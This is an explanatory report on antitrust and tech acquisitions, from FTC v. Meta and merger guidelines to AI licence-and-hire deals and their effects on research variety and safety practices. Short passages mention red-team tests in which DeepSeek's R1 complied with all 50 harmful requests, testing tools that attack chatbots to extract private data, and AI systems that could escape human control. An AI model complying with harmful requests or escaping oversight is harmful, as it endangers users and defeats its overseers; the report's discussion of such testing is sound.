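The court did not have to apply the standard in the Questcor case, because the company, by then part of Mallinckrodt, settled in January 2017, when the FTC filed its complaint. Mallinckrodt paid $100 million, about a tenth of Acthar's annual US sales. It also had to license the US rights to Synacthen for two conditions, including infantile spasms, to another developer.

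The FTC's largest case of this kind concerned Facebook's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The FTC reviewed both deals and allowed them, then sued in 2020. In its complaint, it quoted an email in which Mark Zuckerberg wrote that "what we're really buying is time". On 18 November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled for the company, now called Meta, without deciding whether the purchases had harmed competition.

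Boasberg's ruling depended partly on whether Meta was a monopolist at the time of the trial, whatever it had been in 2012, because the FTC had sued under a law that lets a court stop violations that are happening now or about to happen. The FTC defined the market as apps for keeping up with friends and family, which left only Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and the much smaller MeWe. Boasberg added TikTok and YouTube, because Facebook and Instagram users now mostly watch videos from strangers. In that larger market, Meta's share was too low to make it a monopolist.

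The judge relied on evidence of what people did when an app became unavailable. When TikTok went offline for about half a day in January 2025, Facebook and Instagram gained the largest shares of the time users would have spent on it. When Meta's apps failed in October 2021, use of TikTok and YouTube rose more than use of Snapchat. An expert hired by Meta also paid people to use its apps less, and many of them switched to YouTube and TikTok.

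This is good evidence that the apps compete for people's time today, but weaker evidence about Meta's market power. People who lose an app will spend the time on something else, even if they like it much less. The relevant test is how many would leave if the app got slightly worse, and Boasberg acknowledged that he couldn't apply it directly. A monopolist may also have already made its product so much worse that some users find a poor substitute attractive. The American Antitrust Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter enforcement, has asked the appeals court to throw out the ruling and criticises its reliance on Meta's experiments.

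The FTC announced its appeal on 20 January 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case*, 2026). It mainly argues that the court should have asked whether Meta had a monopoly when the FTC sued (Koenig, *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*, 2026). Meta replied in August that the FTC's reading of the law is unprecedented (MLex, *Meta urges US appeals court to affirm win in FTC's monopolization case*, 2026). The appeal was still pending in October.

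The FTC might lose its case against Meta even if it wins the argument about timing. TikTok entered the US market in 2018, two years before the FTC sued, so Meta could argue that TikTok was already part of its market. Appeals courts also rarely overturn a trial judge's findings of fact.

A section 7 case does not require a monopoly, but it might have run into the same timing problem, because section 7 also refers to the present and the future, as the law firm Steptoe points out. The National Association of Attorneys General objects that today's market can't show what was reasonably probable when a deal took place, or what Instagram would have become on its own.

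### A small chance of a large loss

Suppose a deal has a 20 percent chance of removing a rival that would have been worth 1,000 to consumers. Otherwise, it improves the buyer's product, which is worth 100 to consumers. The expected loss is 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 and the expected gain is 0.8 × 100 = 80, so consumers lose 120 on average. A judge who asks whether harm is more likely than not would still clear the deal, because the chance of harm is only 20 percent.

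Some economists think the judge should use an *expected-harm test*, which compares the expected loss from the acquisition with the expected gain. In 2019 a panel led by the economist Jason Furman recommended such a test, called "balance of harms", to the UK government. UK law has not adopted it.

| Chance of losing the rival | Expected loss | Expected gain | "More likely than not" test | Expected-harm test |
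|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 95 | Clears the deal | Clears the deal |
| 20% | 200 | 80 | Clears the deal | Blocks the deal |
| 60% | 600 | 40 | Blocks the deal | Blocks the deal |

The case for the expected-harm test is strongest when an incumbent buys many start-ups. If it buys eight, each with an independent 20 percent chance of becoming a serious rival, the chance that at least one would have done so is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83 percent. A judge who considers each purchase separately and requires a more than 50 percent chance that the start-up would have become a serious rival would clear all eight. Section 7 also leaves room for the test because it prohibits deals whose effect "may be" to reduce competition.

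The argument against this approach is that the result depends on numbers nobody can measure. In the example, the deal harms consumers on average if the chance of losing the rival is above one in eleven, or about 9 percent. No judge can reliably tell a 5 percent chance from a 20 percent chance for a two-year-old company. The figure of 1,000 is just as uncertain. An authority could justify blocking almost any purchase by saying that the start-up had a 1 percent chance of becoming the next Google.

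The test would also block many harmless deals. If the authority blocked ten deals like the one in the example, about eight of them would not have removed a rival. The risk of a blocked sale would also discourage some founders.

A reasonable compromise would be to use the expected-harm test only for buyers that already dominate a market, where losing a rival does the most harm. Two bills in Congress have taken a similar but simpler approach, though neither has become law. A 2025 Senate bill would prohibit companies with more than half of a market from buying a company that has a "reasonable probability" of competing with them. A 2021 House bill would have required the largest online platforms to show by clear and convincing evidence that a target was not a potential competitor.

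### What the 2023 Merger Guidelines changed

The FTC and the Justice Department tried to make such cases easier in their 2023 Merger Guidelines, which explain how they judge deals. Guideline 4 covers targets that would probably have entered a market, or that existing sellers see as likely entrants. Guideline 6 covers a dominant company's purchase of a company that "could grow into a significant rival", a much lower standard than a probability above 50 percent. Under Guideline 8, the agencies may assess a series of purchases together. Courts may follow the Guidelines but don't have to.

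In *The 2023 Merger Guidelines and High-Tech Merger Enforcement* (2026), the economist Edward Snyder identified 41 deals by Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft between January 2024 and June 2026, including licence-and-hire deals. The agencies did not bring a section 7 case against any of them. Snyder examined ten closely, including Inflection, Adept, Character.AI and Windsurf, and argues that the Guidelines would have supported a complaint against each, though not necessarily a successful one. The agencies also did not challenge a series of eight AI-related deals by Alphabet, which cost more than $40 billion in total.

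Snyder argues that the harms described in the Guidelines occur only under certain conditions, and that the evidence for those conditions doesn't exist when a company announces a deal. He therefore expects monopoly cases, in which courts look back at an established record, to be the better tool. The Meta ruling shows a weakness in that approach, because the market had changed by the time the record existed.

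Even without lawsuits, the Guidelines may have discouraged some purchases before they were announced, or led buyers to choose licence-and-hire deals instead. Most of the 41 deals were also below the reporting threshold. Outside the five companies, the Guidelines mattered in the Edwards case, where Contreras cited the passage that lets the agencies define a market around products that don't yet exist.

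### Applying the rules to an AI deal

Suppose the owner of a popular AI assistant buys a start-up whose AI agent prepares tax returns. In a market for AI assistants, the start-up has almost no share. In a market for AI tax agents, the buyer has no share and the start-up is one of a dozen competitors. In a market for all tax software, both companies are small. The authority can't presume harm in any of these markets, and a judge may doubt that any of them will exist in the same form in two years.

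The authority could argue that the buyer would otherwise have built its own tax agent, as the FTC argued about Meta and fitness apps. This would be easier to prove in AI, because the buyer's general model can probably do much of the work already. But if the buyer could enter so easily, so could every other company with a good model. So evidence that the buyer would have entered is also evidence that losing one competitor does little harm.

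Potential-competition theories work better if something scarce keeps other companies out, as the need for US trials did in the heart valve case. In AI, the barrier might be exclusive data or the years it takes to design a chip. The second barrier makes Nvidia's deal with Groq a stronger candidate than most, although a US court might first have to decide whether section 7 covers a non-exclusive licence combined with hiring. Sanofi's deal with Maze was also a licence, but an exclusive one. Casetext's research service already competed with Westlaw, so the plaintiff in that case doesn't need a potential-competition theory for that part of it.

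Rapid change in AI also makes judges cautious. The law firm Wilson Sonsini, which has represented Scale AI, points to the government's search monopoly case against Google. The 2020 complaint did not mention AI, but the 2024 ruling that Google had broken the law included a section on it. By September 2025 the judge regarded generative AI as a young threat to Google, which was part of his reason for rejecting the government's harsher remedies. He also ordered Google to share data with generative AI companies.

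### Whether a completed deal can be undone

Courts have sometimes ordered buyers to undo completed purchases. In 2012 Bazaarvoice, whose software let online shops display customer reviews, bought its main competitor, PowerReviews, for about $168 million. Bazaarvoice did not have to report the deal, but the Justice Department sued in January 2013, and a year later Judge William Orrick ruled the purchase unlawful. Bazaarvoice had argued that the market was changing quickly and that companies such as Amazon and Google could enter it, but Orrick found no evidence that they would. Bazaarvoice sold PowerReviews in 2014 for $30 million.

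The PowerReviews case moved fast, and the company still had a product and customers to sell. Delay makes a sale harder to order and to carry out. Most US states sued over Instagram and WhatsApp at the same time as the FTC, and in 2023 an appeals court held that they had waited too long. In *Microsoft*, the same court upheld much of the finding against the company but overturned an order to break it up. The court required stronger proof that the conduct had caused the monopoly to justify a break-up than to find a violation.

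Killer acquisitions are the hardest purchases to undo because the buyer has stopped the project. A court can order the buyer to license the technology, but the project may already have been delayed for years. Mallinckrodt agreed to license Synacthen only after the US project had lost more than three years. If the plaintiff in the Casetext case wins, a court could in principle order Thomson Reuters to sell CoCounsel, but Casetext's research service has closed, so a new owner would have to win back its customers.

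## What these deals do to the variety of technical approaches

When a buyer stops a project, customers lose a product, and everyone may lose an approach that nobody else was trying. Variety, meaning the number of distinct research lines companies are pursuing at once, matters because nobody knows in advance which line will work. If two teams pursue independent lines with a 30 percent chance of success each, the chance that at least one succeeds is 51 percent (1 − 0.7 × 0.7), compared with 30 percent if both pursue the same line and its success depends only on whether the idea is sound.

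A second team working on the same idea raises the chance of success a little, because the first team may make mistakes even if the idea is sound. Suppose an idea has a 37.5 percent chance of being sound, and each team has an 80 percent chance of making a sound idea work. One team would succeed 30 percent of the time, and two teams 36 percent of the time.

The loss also depends on how many lines of research remain. If each has a 30 percent chance of succeeding, going from two lines to one lowers the chance that at least one succeeds by 21 percentage points, while going from ten to nine lowers it by about one point.

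### Which lines survive a purchase

In Letina's model in *The road not taken*, a merger reduces both the variety of research projects and the amount of duplicated research. A company with two laboratories gains little if both make the same discovery, so it has reason to stop duplicate projects. It also has less reason to fund a distinct project if a second success would take sales from the first. But Denicolò and Polo, in *Duplicative Research, Mergers and Innovation*, show that a merger can increase innovation by preventing duplication, and that this is more likely when the two companies' projects are closely correlated.

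Competition authorities look for overlap between products, but the variety of technical approaches depends on whether the methods differ. A purchase is most likely to reduce that variety when the start-up serves the buyer's customers by a different method. If the methods are the same, the purchase may reduce competition without reducing variety.

Evidence from consumer products is consistent with Letina's model. In *Product Repositioning by Merging Firms*, Atalay, Sorensen and colleagues examined 66 mergers between makers of packaged consumer goods. The merging companies ended up with fewer products, and the ones they kept were more alike. But the study covered products for sale, and a company can drop a product without abandoning any research.

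The prospect of a sale can also change what a start-up attempts. *The Novelty of Innovation* (Matouschek and Callander, 2021) models an entrant that chooses how far to depart from existing technology, where a bolder departure has a less certain result. An entrant that can't sell itself chooses a more novel technology than the incumbent would, but one that can sell itself chooses a less novel technology, because it tries to be worth as much as possible to the incumbent.

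A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose an entrant could earn 30 from a product similar to the incumbent's, which would reduce the incumbent's profit by 60. A more unusual product would earn the entrant 35 and reduce the incumbent's profit by 10. An entrant that has to stay independent builds the unusual product. If it can sell to the incumbent and the two split the gain, the similar product sells for 45, halfway between 30 and 60. The incumbent has no reason to buy the unusual product merely to stop it, so the entrant builds the similar one, which brings in 45 instead of 35.

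Letina and colleagues reach a conclusion more favourable to acquisitions, since in their model a ban on buying start-ups can lead the entrant to drop its most expensive research lines. The loss is especially large if those lines are also the most likely to produce a drastic innovation. Their entrant chooses among projects that differ mainly in cost, while the entrant in Matouschek and Callander's model chooses how unusual to be. The hope of a buyout could therefore lead a start-up to pursue more research lines while making each one more conventional.

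### When the buyer can do more with a line

A start-up may be unable to finish what it began, especially if the work needs a lot of computing power. Letina and colleagues cite Fumagalli and co-authors (2023), who show that the prospect of being bought can encourage start-ups to innovate by easing their shortage of money.

Suppose a start-up's technical approach has a 30 percent chance of success if the company raises another round of funding, and no chance otherwise. If the company has a 50 percent chance of raising the money, the approach has a 15 percent chance overall. A buyer with plenty of money and chips could raise the chance of success to 40 percent by continuing the work, but might also drop it. The purchase improves the approach's chances if the buyer is more than 37.5 percent likely to continue, since 0.375 × 0.4 = 0.15. If the start-up was certain to raise the money, the buyer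 would have to be more than 75 percent likely to continue.

The case for buying a start-up is strongest when it has a promising technical approach and no realistic way to fund it. Founders who are selling have an incentive to describe their company that way.

### What break-ups and forced licensing did to research

Companies choose when to merge, so a fall in research after a merger may have other causes. Cases where a government reorganised a company for its own reasons make better tests. The break-up of the German chemical company IG Farben is one of the best of these cases, because the Allied powers ordered it over the company's role in the war and its crimes, not to increase competition.

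A 1925 merger created IG Farben, which at its height held up to 16.5 percent of German inventors' chemical patents. In 1952 the Allies split it into BASF, Bayer, Hoechst and about a dozen smaller companies, mostly along the borders of their occupation zones. In *Competition and Innovation*, Poege (2022) used inventors' locations to work out which successor would have held each pre-war patent. He then calculated how much the split would have reduced concentration in each of 135 classes of chemical technology.

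His measure of concentration sums the squares of the companies' percentage shares, so a single owner of everything scores 10,000. In synthetic plastics, the split would have lowered the score from 2,647 to 869. Patenting in the more and less affected classes followed the same trend until 1952 and then diverged. Patenting, adjusted for patent quality, rose 77 percent more in classes where the score fell by 200 points than in classes where it did not fall. Companies with no connection to IG Farben accounted for most of the increase.

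The direction of this result is more certain than its size. Poege accounted for bombing, the dismantling of factories and the division of Germany, and the estimate changed little. But his formula uses logarithms, which give large effects even for small changes. If a company with 20 percent of a field bought one with 1 percent, the score would rise by 40 points. Applied in reverse, the formula would link that rise to about a third fewer patents, which is hard to believe for one small purchase.

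IG Farben's successors kept working in the same technology classes, but the text of their patents became less alike, which suggests that each developed its own approach. That comparison covers only a few companies, so it is weaker evidence than the patent counts. Research by all companies in the affected classes also became more dispersed. The successors received free licences to all of IG Farben's old patents, so shared access to technology may explain some of the increase in research.

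A 1956 US settlement provides a test of shared access without a breakup. It required the Bell System, which ran most of the country's telephone service, to license all 7,820 of its existing patents for free. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) found that citations to these patents in other companies' later patents rose by 17 percent over the first five years. The increase was 32 percent among start-ups and individual inventors and about 6 percent among large, old companies.

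The increase occurred only outside telephone equipment. Bell's operating companies still bought their equipment from Bell's own factory and refused to connect other makers' telephones, so a competitor with free access to the patents had almost nobody to sell to.

In 1984 the US government separated Bell's local telephone companies from the rest of Bell, and competitors gained the local companies as customers. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compared technologies in which Bell had been active with similar ones in which it had not. Patents by US inventors rose by 19 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 7 to 31 percent). Bell's own patenting fell by 24 percent, but its output of important patents did not fall.

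Watzinger and Schnitzer also measured variety directly, by counting the patent office's narrow technology subgroups that had at least one new patent in a year. Computer networks laid out as a loop and as a star, for example, fall into different subgroups. The count rose by 8.9 percent. This measure is much like the definition of variety used here, since it covers approaches that somebody was trying.

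These studies concern some of the largest companies of their time, and the effects of buying a start-up aren't simply the reverse of the effects of a break-up. A study of mergers by Haucap, Rasch and Stiebale (2019), which Poege summarises, provides more direct evidence. Patent applications fell by around 30 percent at the merged companies and 7 percent at their competitors, compared with similar companies. Other studies of mergers have found no effect.

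### What happened to Groq's chips and other absorbed work

Siegel Singh (2026) argues in *What Happens When Unicorns Exist, But Don't Exit* that licence-and-hire deals that escape review leave customers with less diverse technology. She gives no measurements, so the claim needs checking case by case.

Groq had the most distinctive technology of the start-ups in the main deals. Nvidia's graphics processors keep most of a model's data in separate memory chips. Groq's processor keeps the data in fast memory beside the computing units, and software plans every step in advance. This design produces very quick responses for an individual user, but graphics processors do more total work for the same electricity.

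Nvidia kept Groq's design, and on 24 August 2026, eight months after the deal, NVIDIA (2026) announced that a system built from Groq's chips was in full production. In a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, the system generated 3,400 tokens (pieces of words) a second with the open model Gemma 4, and NVIDIA says it responded four times as fast as the nearest alternative. That alternative appears to be from Cerebras, another specialist chip maker, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026).

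This is strong evidence against a killer acquisition, but Groq's chips used to be an alternative to Nvidia's processors, and Nvidia now sells them as an addition. In the combined system, graphics processors read the user's input and do part of the work of producing the answer, while Groq's chips do the rest. Nvidia has also added the chips to CUDA, the software that programmers use for its own processors.

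The pairing makes engineering sense because a whole rack of 256 Groq chips holds only 128 gigabytes in its fast memory. It also suits Nvidia commercially. The replacement effect gives Nvidia a reason to improve Groq's design where graphics processors are weak, but less reason to develop it into a full substitute, as an independent Groq would have wanted to do.

The future of Groq's chip line now depends mostly on Nvidia. ServeTheHome reports that most of Groq's talent has moved to Nvidia, which currently buys the chips from Groq and is developing its own version. Groq still runs its cloud service and plans to be an early customer for the new system. If Nvidia dropped the design, Groq would have few of the people who know how to improve it.

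Adept's work also moved to its buyer, Amazon. The start-up was training models to operate ordinary software for users. In 2025 the Amazon laboratory run by Adept's former chief executive released Nova Act, a model that operates a web browser. OpenAI and Anthropic were building similar agents by then, so the approach survived the loss of Adept as an independent team.

Inflection and Character.AI are better examples of work that stopped, but their general-purpose models mostly used the same approach as their larger competitors' models. Noam Shazeer of Character.AI co-wrote the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most leading language models. When the two start-ups stopped building these models, the field lost two large teams but probably little technical variety.

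All of these start-ups were well known, so their cases are weak evidence about unusual methods that buyers may have dropped before anyone announced them.

### Whether leading models are becoming alike

Two accurate models will agree on most questions because both are right, so researchers compare their mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree only a third of the time. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

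Some of this agreement may come from the tests. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and when the answer key contains an error, two good models may both be marked wrong for the same correct answer. As models improve, such questions make up a larger share of their remaining mistakes. The studies also predate the leading models of late 2026.

Acquisitions can explain only a small part of the similarity. Kim and colleagues found that the errors of larger, more accurate models were highly correlated even when the models had different designs and came from different companies. Developers train on much of the same public text, read the same research and hire from one another. Some also train new models on the output of existing ones. As early as 1987, Dasgupta and Maskin noted in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* that separate teams often make similar scientific advances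 independently, partly because they draw on the same public knowledge.

Suppose ten companies develop AI models, eight by the standard method and two by unusual methods of their own, so there are three approaches in all. If incumbents absorb three of the eight, all three approaches survive. If an incumbent instead absorbs one of the unusual companies and stops its work, only two approaches remain, even though nine companies are left. The number of AI companies that have disappeared is therefore a poor measure of lost variety.

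### What adds variety back

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, let a small team try a new idea without first training a large model. That is why Character.AI could keep its chatbots running on other developers' models. The 1956 Bell settlement suggests that new and small companies gain the most from free access to technology, if they can reach customers. But teams that build on the same open model inherit its weaknesses, so open weights probably add more variety in products than in the underlying methods.

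Departing staff are the other main source of variety. Gordon Teal left Bell's laboratories for Texas Instruments and William Shockley left to start his own semiconductor company, both taking knowledge of the transistor with them. Groq's founder had worked on Google's AI chips, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. A researcher whose employer rejects an idea can look for investors who like it. Employees who join through an acquisition tend to leave sooner than other recruits.

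Siegel Singh argues that licence-and-hire deals weaken this process. Early employees often use the proceeds of one start-up's sale to found another, but these deals may pay the leaders well and leave other staff with little. Fewer people would then have the savings to start again. The leaders would have more savings, but the buyer also pays them the most to stay.

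## What these deals do to safety practices

When an AI developer sells to a larger one or loses its team, its safety practices usually end or come under the buyer's control. People who worry about dangerous AI disagree about whether this is bad. With fewer companies competing, each may feel less pressure to skip precautions. But fewer companies means fewer independent safety standards, fewer employers for safety researchers and fewer models to compare with the buyer's.

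### Why fewer racers might be safer

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability level between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team that cuts its safety from 0.9 to 0.6 therefore gains 0.3 on its rivals, but if it wins, the risk of disaster is 40 percent instead of 10 percent.

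Two other numbers affect the result. The maximum capability measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If it is 1, a team with no skill can draw level with the most skilled team possible by dropping every precaution. If it is 5, dropping every precaution closes only a fifth of that gap. *Enmity* measures how much a team minds losing, from 0 if it doesn't care who wins to 1 if it sees a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster.

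In the simplest version, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Each then chooses

safety = maximum capability ÷ (enmity × number of teams),

or full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With a maximum capability of 1 and an enmity of 1, two teams choose 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 percent. A team in a crowded race is unlikely to win anyway, so it has less to lose by taking risks.

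The table uses the model's formulas to calculate the chance of disaster when enmity is 0.5.

| What each team knows | Skill matters little (maximum 1): two teams | Five teams | Skill matters a lot (maximum 5): two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Extra teams make the race safer only when skill matters a lot and each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and having more rivals makes a weak team less likely to win. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the most helpful way to change the number of teams would be to encourage them to merge.

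The bottom row is probably closest to today's industry, because developers sell their models and publish test results, which gives each a fair idea of where the others stand. There, the winner's safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by enmity, so once the ranking is known, removing a team in fourth place changes nothing. Inflection, Adept and Character.AI were not among the leaders, so the model gives little reason to think the race became safer when they stopped building large models.

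Who buys a start-up can affect safety more than the number of teams does. In a model of an AI race with an enmity of 0.5, a leader that is ahead by 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.4. If it hires a start-up's team and extends its lead to 0.3, it can raise its safety level to 0.6. If the runner-up hires the same team and cuts the lead to 0.1, the leader lowers its safety level to 0.2. However, the model treats safety only as a disadvantage in the race, and leaves out the incentive to be careful when customers pay for reliable products.

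Developers say that rivals affect their precautions. In April 2025 OpenAI said in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which each company would prefer everyone to slow down but loses if it slows down alone.

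### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's 2018 Charter describes a way to reduce the number of competitors without an acquisition. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The Charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The details would be settled in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

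The promise was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed OpenAI's plans to restructure, considers it and the rest of the Charter to have survived the 2025 restructuring. But *OpenAI just changed its principles* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that OpenAI's April 2026 statement of principles leaves the promise out. OpenAI instead says there that it expects to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further".

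The promise is weak protection even if it still applies. OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious and close enough to success, and it would have to stop competing just when winning was worth most. A rival could not easily enforce the promise, because it has no contract with OpenAI.

### What an independent rival contributes

Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* gives the opposite view in its title. Competition could help partly because outsiders can judge a model's safety better when they have others to compare it with. In January 2025, a team at Cisco, the network equipment maker, and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful requests on R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. R1 refused none of them. OpenAI's o1-preview gave in only 26 percent of the time, which showed that a model could resist the researchers' methods.

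Rivals can also test each other's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and both published the results. Each had staff who knew how to look for problems and a commercial interest in finding them. A merged company could run the same tests but would have less reason to publish a bad result.

Researchers who think their employer is careless about safety need other employers they could join. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had taken a back seat to products. He joined Anthropic within weeks. The threat of such departures gives safety staff some influence over their employer, and each acquisition that removes a possible employer slightly weakens that influence. This applies the monopsony argument of Bar-Isaac and colleagues to working conditions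 instead of pay.

Nobody appears to have tested either argument by comparing safety spending, test results or accident rates at AI companies before and after they were bought, so the evidence is a handful of cases.

### Purchases of companies that test AI

A developer can also buy the companies that make tools for testing AI. Four deals show how differently this can turn out.

| Testing company | Deal | Did the buyer develop leading models? | What happened to the tool |
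|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | Cisco bought it in 2024 | No | Cisco built it into a security product, AI Defense |
| Scale AI's evaluation lab | Meta bought 49 percent of Scale in 2025 | Yes | The lab kept publishing rankings that include Meta's rivals |
| Humanloop | Anthropic hired its team in 2025 | Yes | The service closed |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI announced the purchase in March 2026 | Yes | OpenAI and Promptfoo promised to keep the free version going |

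Cisco's purchase of Robust Intelligence raises the least concern. The start-up made software that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses and filters out dangerous inputs and outputs. Cisco sells security to companies that use many developers' models, so it gains by finding faults in all of them. The researchers who tested DeepSeek's model came from Robust Intelligence, which suggests the purchase did not silence them.

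Promptfoo's software lets developers attack their own AI applications before release, for example to see whether a user can trick a chatbot into revealing private data. It works with models from many companies, and Anthropic's course on testing prompts taught people to use it. OpenAI planned to add the technology to Frontier, its platform for businesses that run AI agents. Promptfoo had published its main program under a licence that lets anyone copy and change it, so OpenAI can't withdraw the existing code from its rivals.

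OpenAI could still neglect the free version, or improve it first for its own models. New kinds of attack appear constantly, so a testing tool soon misses important ones if nobody updates it. Customers may use the tool to choose between OpenAI and a competitor, so even a small bias in the default tests could matter. They can check the published tests for bias, but not tests that OpenAI keeps private.

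Humanloop, which helped companies test and monitor their AI applications, is the only one of the four whose tool disappeared. Anthropic said it had not bought Humanloop's assets, so this was another deal to hire the team. Anthropic did not sell a close equivalent, and customers had other suppliers to choose from, so the deal does not look like a killer acquisition. The tool mostly checked the quality of answers, so its closure is weak evidence about how these deals affect safety.

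Scale's lab ranked developers' models using its own tests, and in February 2025 the US government's AI Safety Institute picked Scale as its first approved outside evaluator. Four months later, Meta owned almost half of the company. Summer Yue, who had led the lab, moved to Meta to work on *alignment*, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. Scale still had a reason to rank models fairly, since biased rankings would have been of little use to anyone, but a rival of Meta would reasonably hesitate to show Scale an unreleased model.

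The main checks on these buyers are government institutes and nonprofits such as METR, which no developer has bought, rather than the companies they acquired. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company would match Anthropic's commitment on access for outside evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* describes the arrangement it made with METR the following month, which gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic may ask for narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports.

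This is better evidence of independent checking than who owns any testing tool, though evaluators still depend on developers for access. A developer that refuses access looks bad beside others that grant it, but a sole remaining developer would face no such comparison.

### Who is responsible after the founders leave

A licence-and-hire deal also separates a product from the people who designed it. The lawsuits over Character.AI, whose founders returned to Google in 2024, tested who is legally responsible for a product after such a deal.

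In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google in federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide that February after months of intense conversations with the company's chatbots. She alleged that the company had marketed a defective product to children without adequate safeguards. Families in Texas, Colorado and New York later brought similar claims.

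Setzer died about five months before Google's deal, so the deal could not have caused his death. Garcia based her case against Google on earlier connections. The founders had developed their chatbot technology as Google employees, and she alleged that Google had supplied technology to Character.AI and knew of the dangers. Google replied that the two companies were separate and that it had never designed or managed Character.AI's models.

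In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go forward. She found it plausible that Google was liable as a component maker and for helping Character.AI cause harm. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so the ruling did not establish them. Court filings in January 2026 showed that the families, Character.AI and Google had agreed to settle the cases in all four states. The parties did not publish the terms, and no court decided whether Google was responsible.

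The cases therefore leave the general question open. Suppose a start-up is worth 100, and users it has harmed later win claims of 40. If a buyer takes over the whole company, it takes on the claims too. A licence-and-hire deal might instead pay 90 to the investors and founders and leave 10 in the company. The users could then collect only 10, unless a court recovers some of the payout or also holds the licensee responsible. A buyer that can leave the claims behind also has less reason to examine the start-up's safety record before the deal.

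Character.AI still had a business, and Google was among the defendants, so the families were in a better position than this. Their lawsuits may have helped other users mainly by pressuring the company to change its product. Character.AI announced new protections on the day Garcia's suit became public, later introduced a separate model for teenagers, and in November 2025 barred people under 18 from open-ended chats with its characters.

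The timing of the first changes fits the lawsuits better than it fits the pressure from regulators, which came almost a year later. The FTC opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025, and California passed a law on them the next month.

Litigation can therefore make a product safer. Character.AI's product survived, unlike ROSS's, partly because the two companies faced different kinds of claims. Garcia's suit gave Character.AI a reason to change how its product treated children, and the company could do that and stay open. A competitor that sues over training data gains if the product disappears, and copyright settlements have removed features, such as Udio's downloads, for reasons unrelated to safety. A safety lawsuit can still close a small company when a richer, equally careless one would survive.

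### What happened to the start-ups' own commitments

Inflection is the clearest case of an absorbed developer with published safety commitments. In July 2023 it was one of seven companies that promised the White House to test their models before release, including with outside experts. In May 2024, two months after Microsoft hired most of its staff, Inflection signed further commitments at a summit in Seoul, including a promise to publish a framework for severe risks by February 2025.

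Microsoft published a frontier safety policy, but Inflection is missing from METR's list of the twelve companies that had done so by the end of 2025. This gap is less worrying because Inflection had stopped competing to build the largest models, and the commitments to publish such policies concern the most powerful ones. In practice, Inflection's commitment no longer had any models to cover, and the engineers who moved to Microsoft came under its policy.

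Some founders may have brought their views on safety to their new companies. Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division, said in December 2025 that it would not continue to develop a system that could escape human control. It is unknown whether Microsoft would act on this, and a founder has less influence in a company with many other executives.

Character.AI's safety staff seem to have grown after the founders left. In October 2024 the company announced that it had hired a head of trust and safety and a head of content policy over the previous months. Adept had no public product and Windsurf built on other companies' models, so neither has much of a safety record to study. Researchers could learn more by tracing where each start-up's safety staff went and whether they still did safety work a year later.

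### Agreeing to slow down

Rivals could also ease the pressure to race by agreeing to slow down. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow development if that becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Around the same time, Altman said that developers might have to pace themselves to give society time to prepare. He had just paused OpenAI's model training after a security breach at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

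Competitors that agree to hold back their products risk breaking Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that certain safety conversations between companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver and that government mediation would help. Two days later Sam Altman said OpenAI would not wait for a waiver. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

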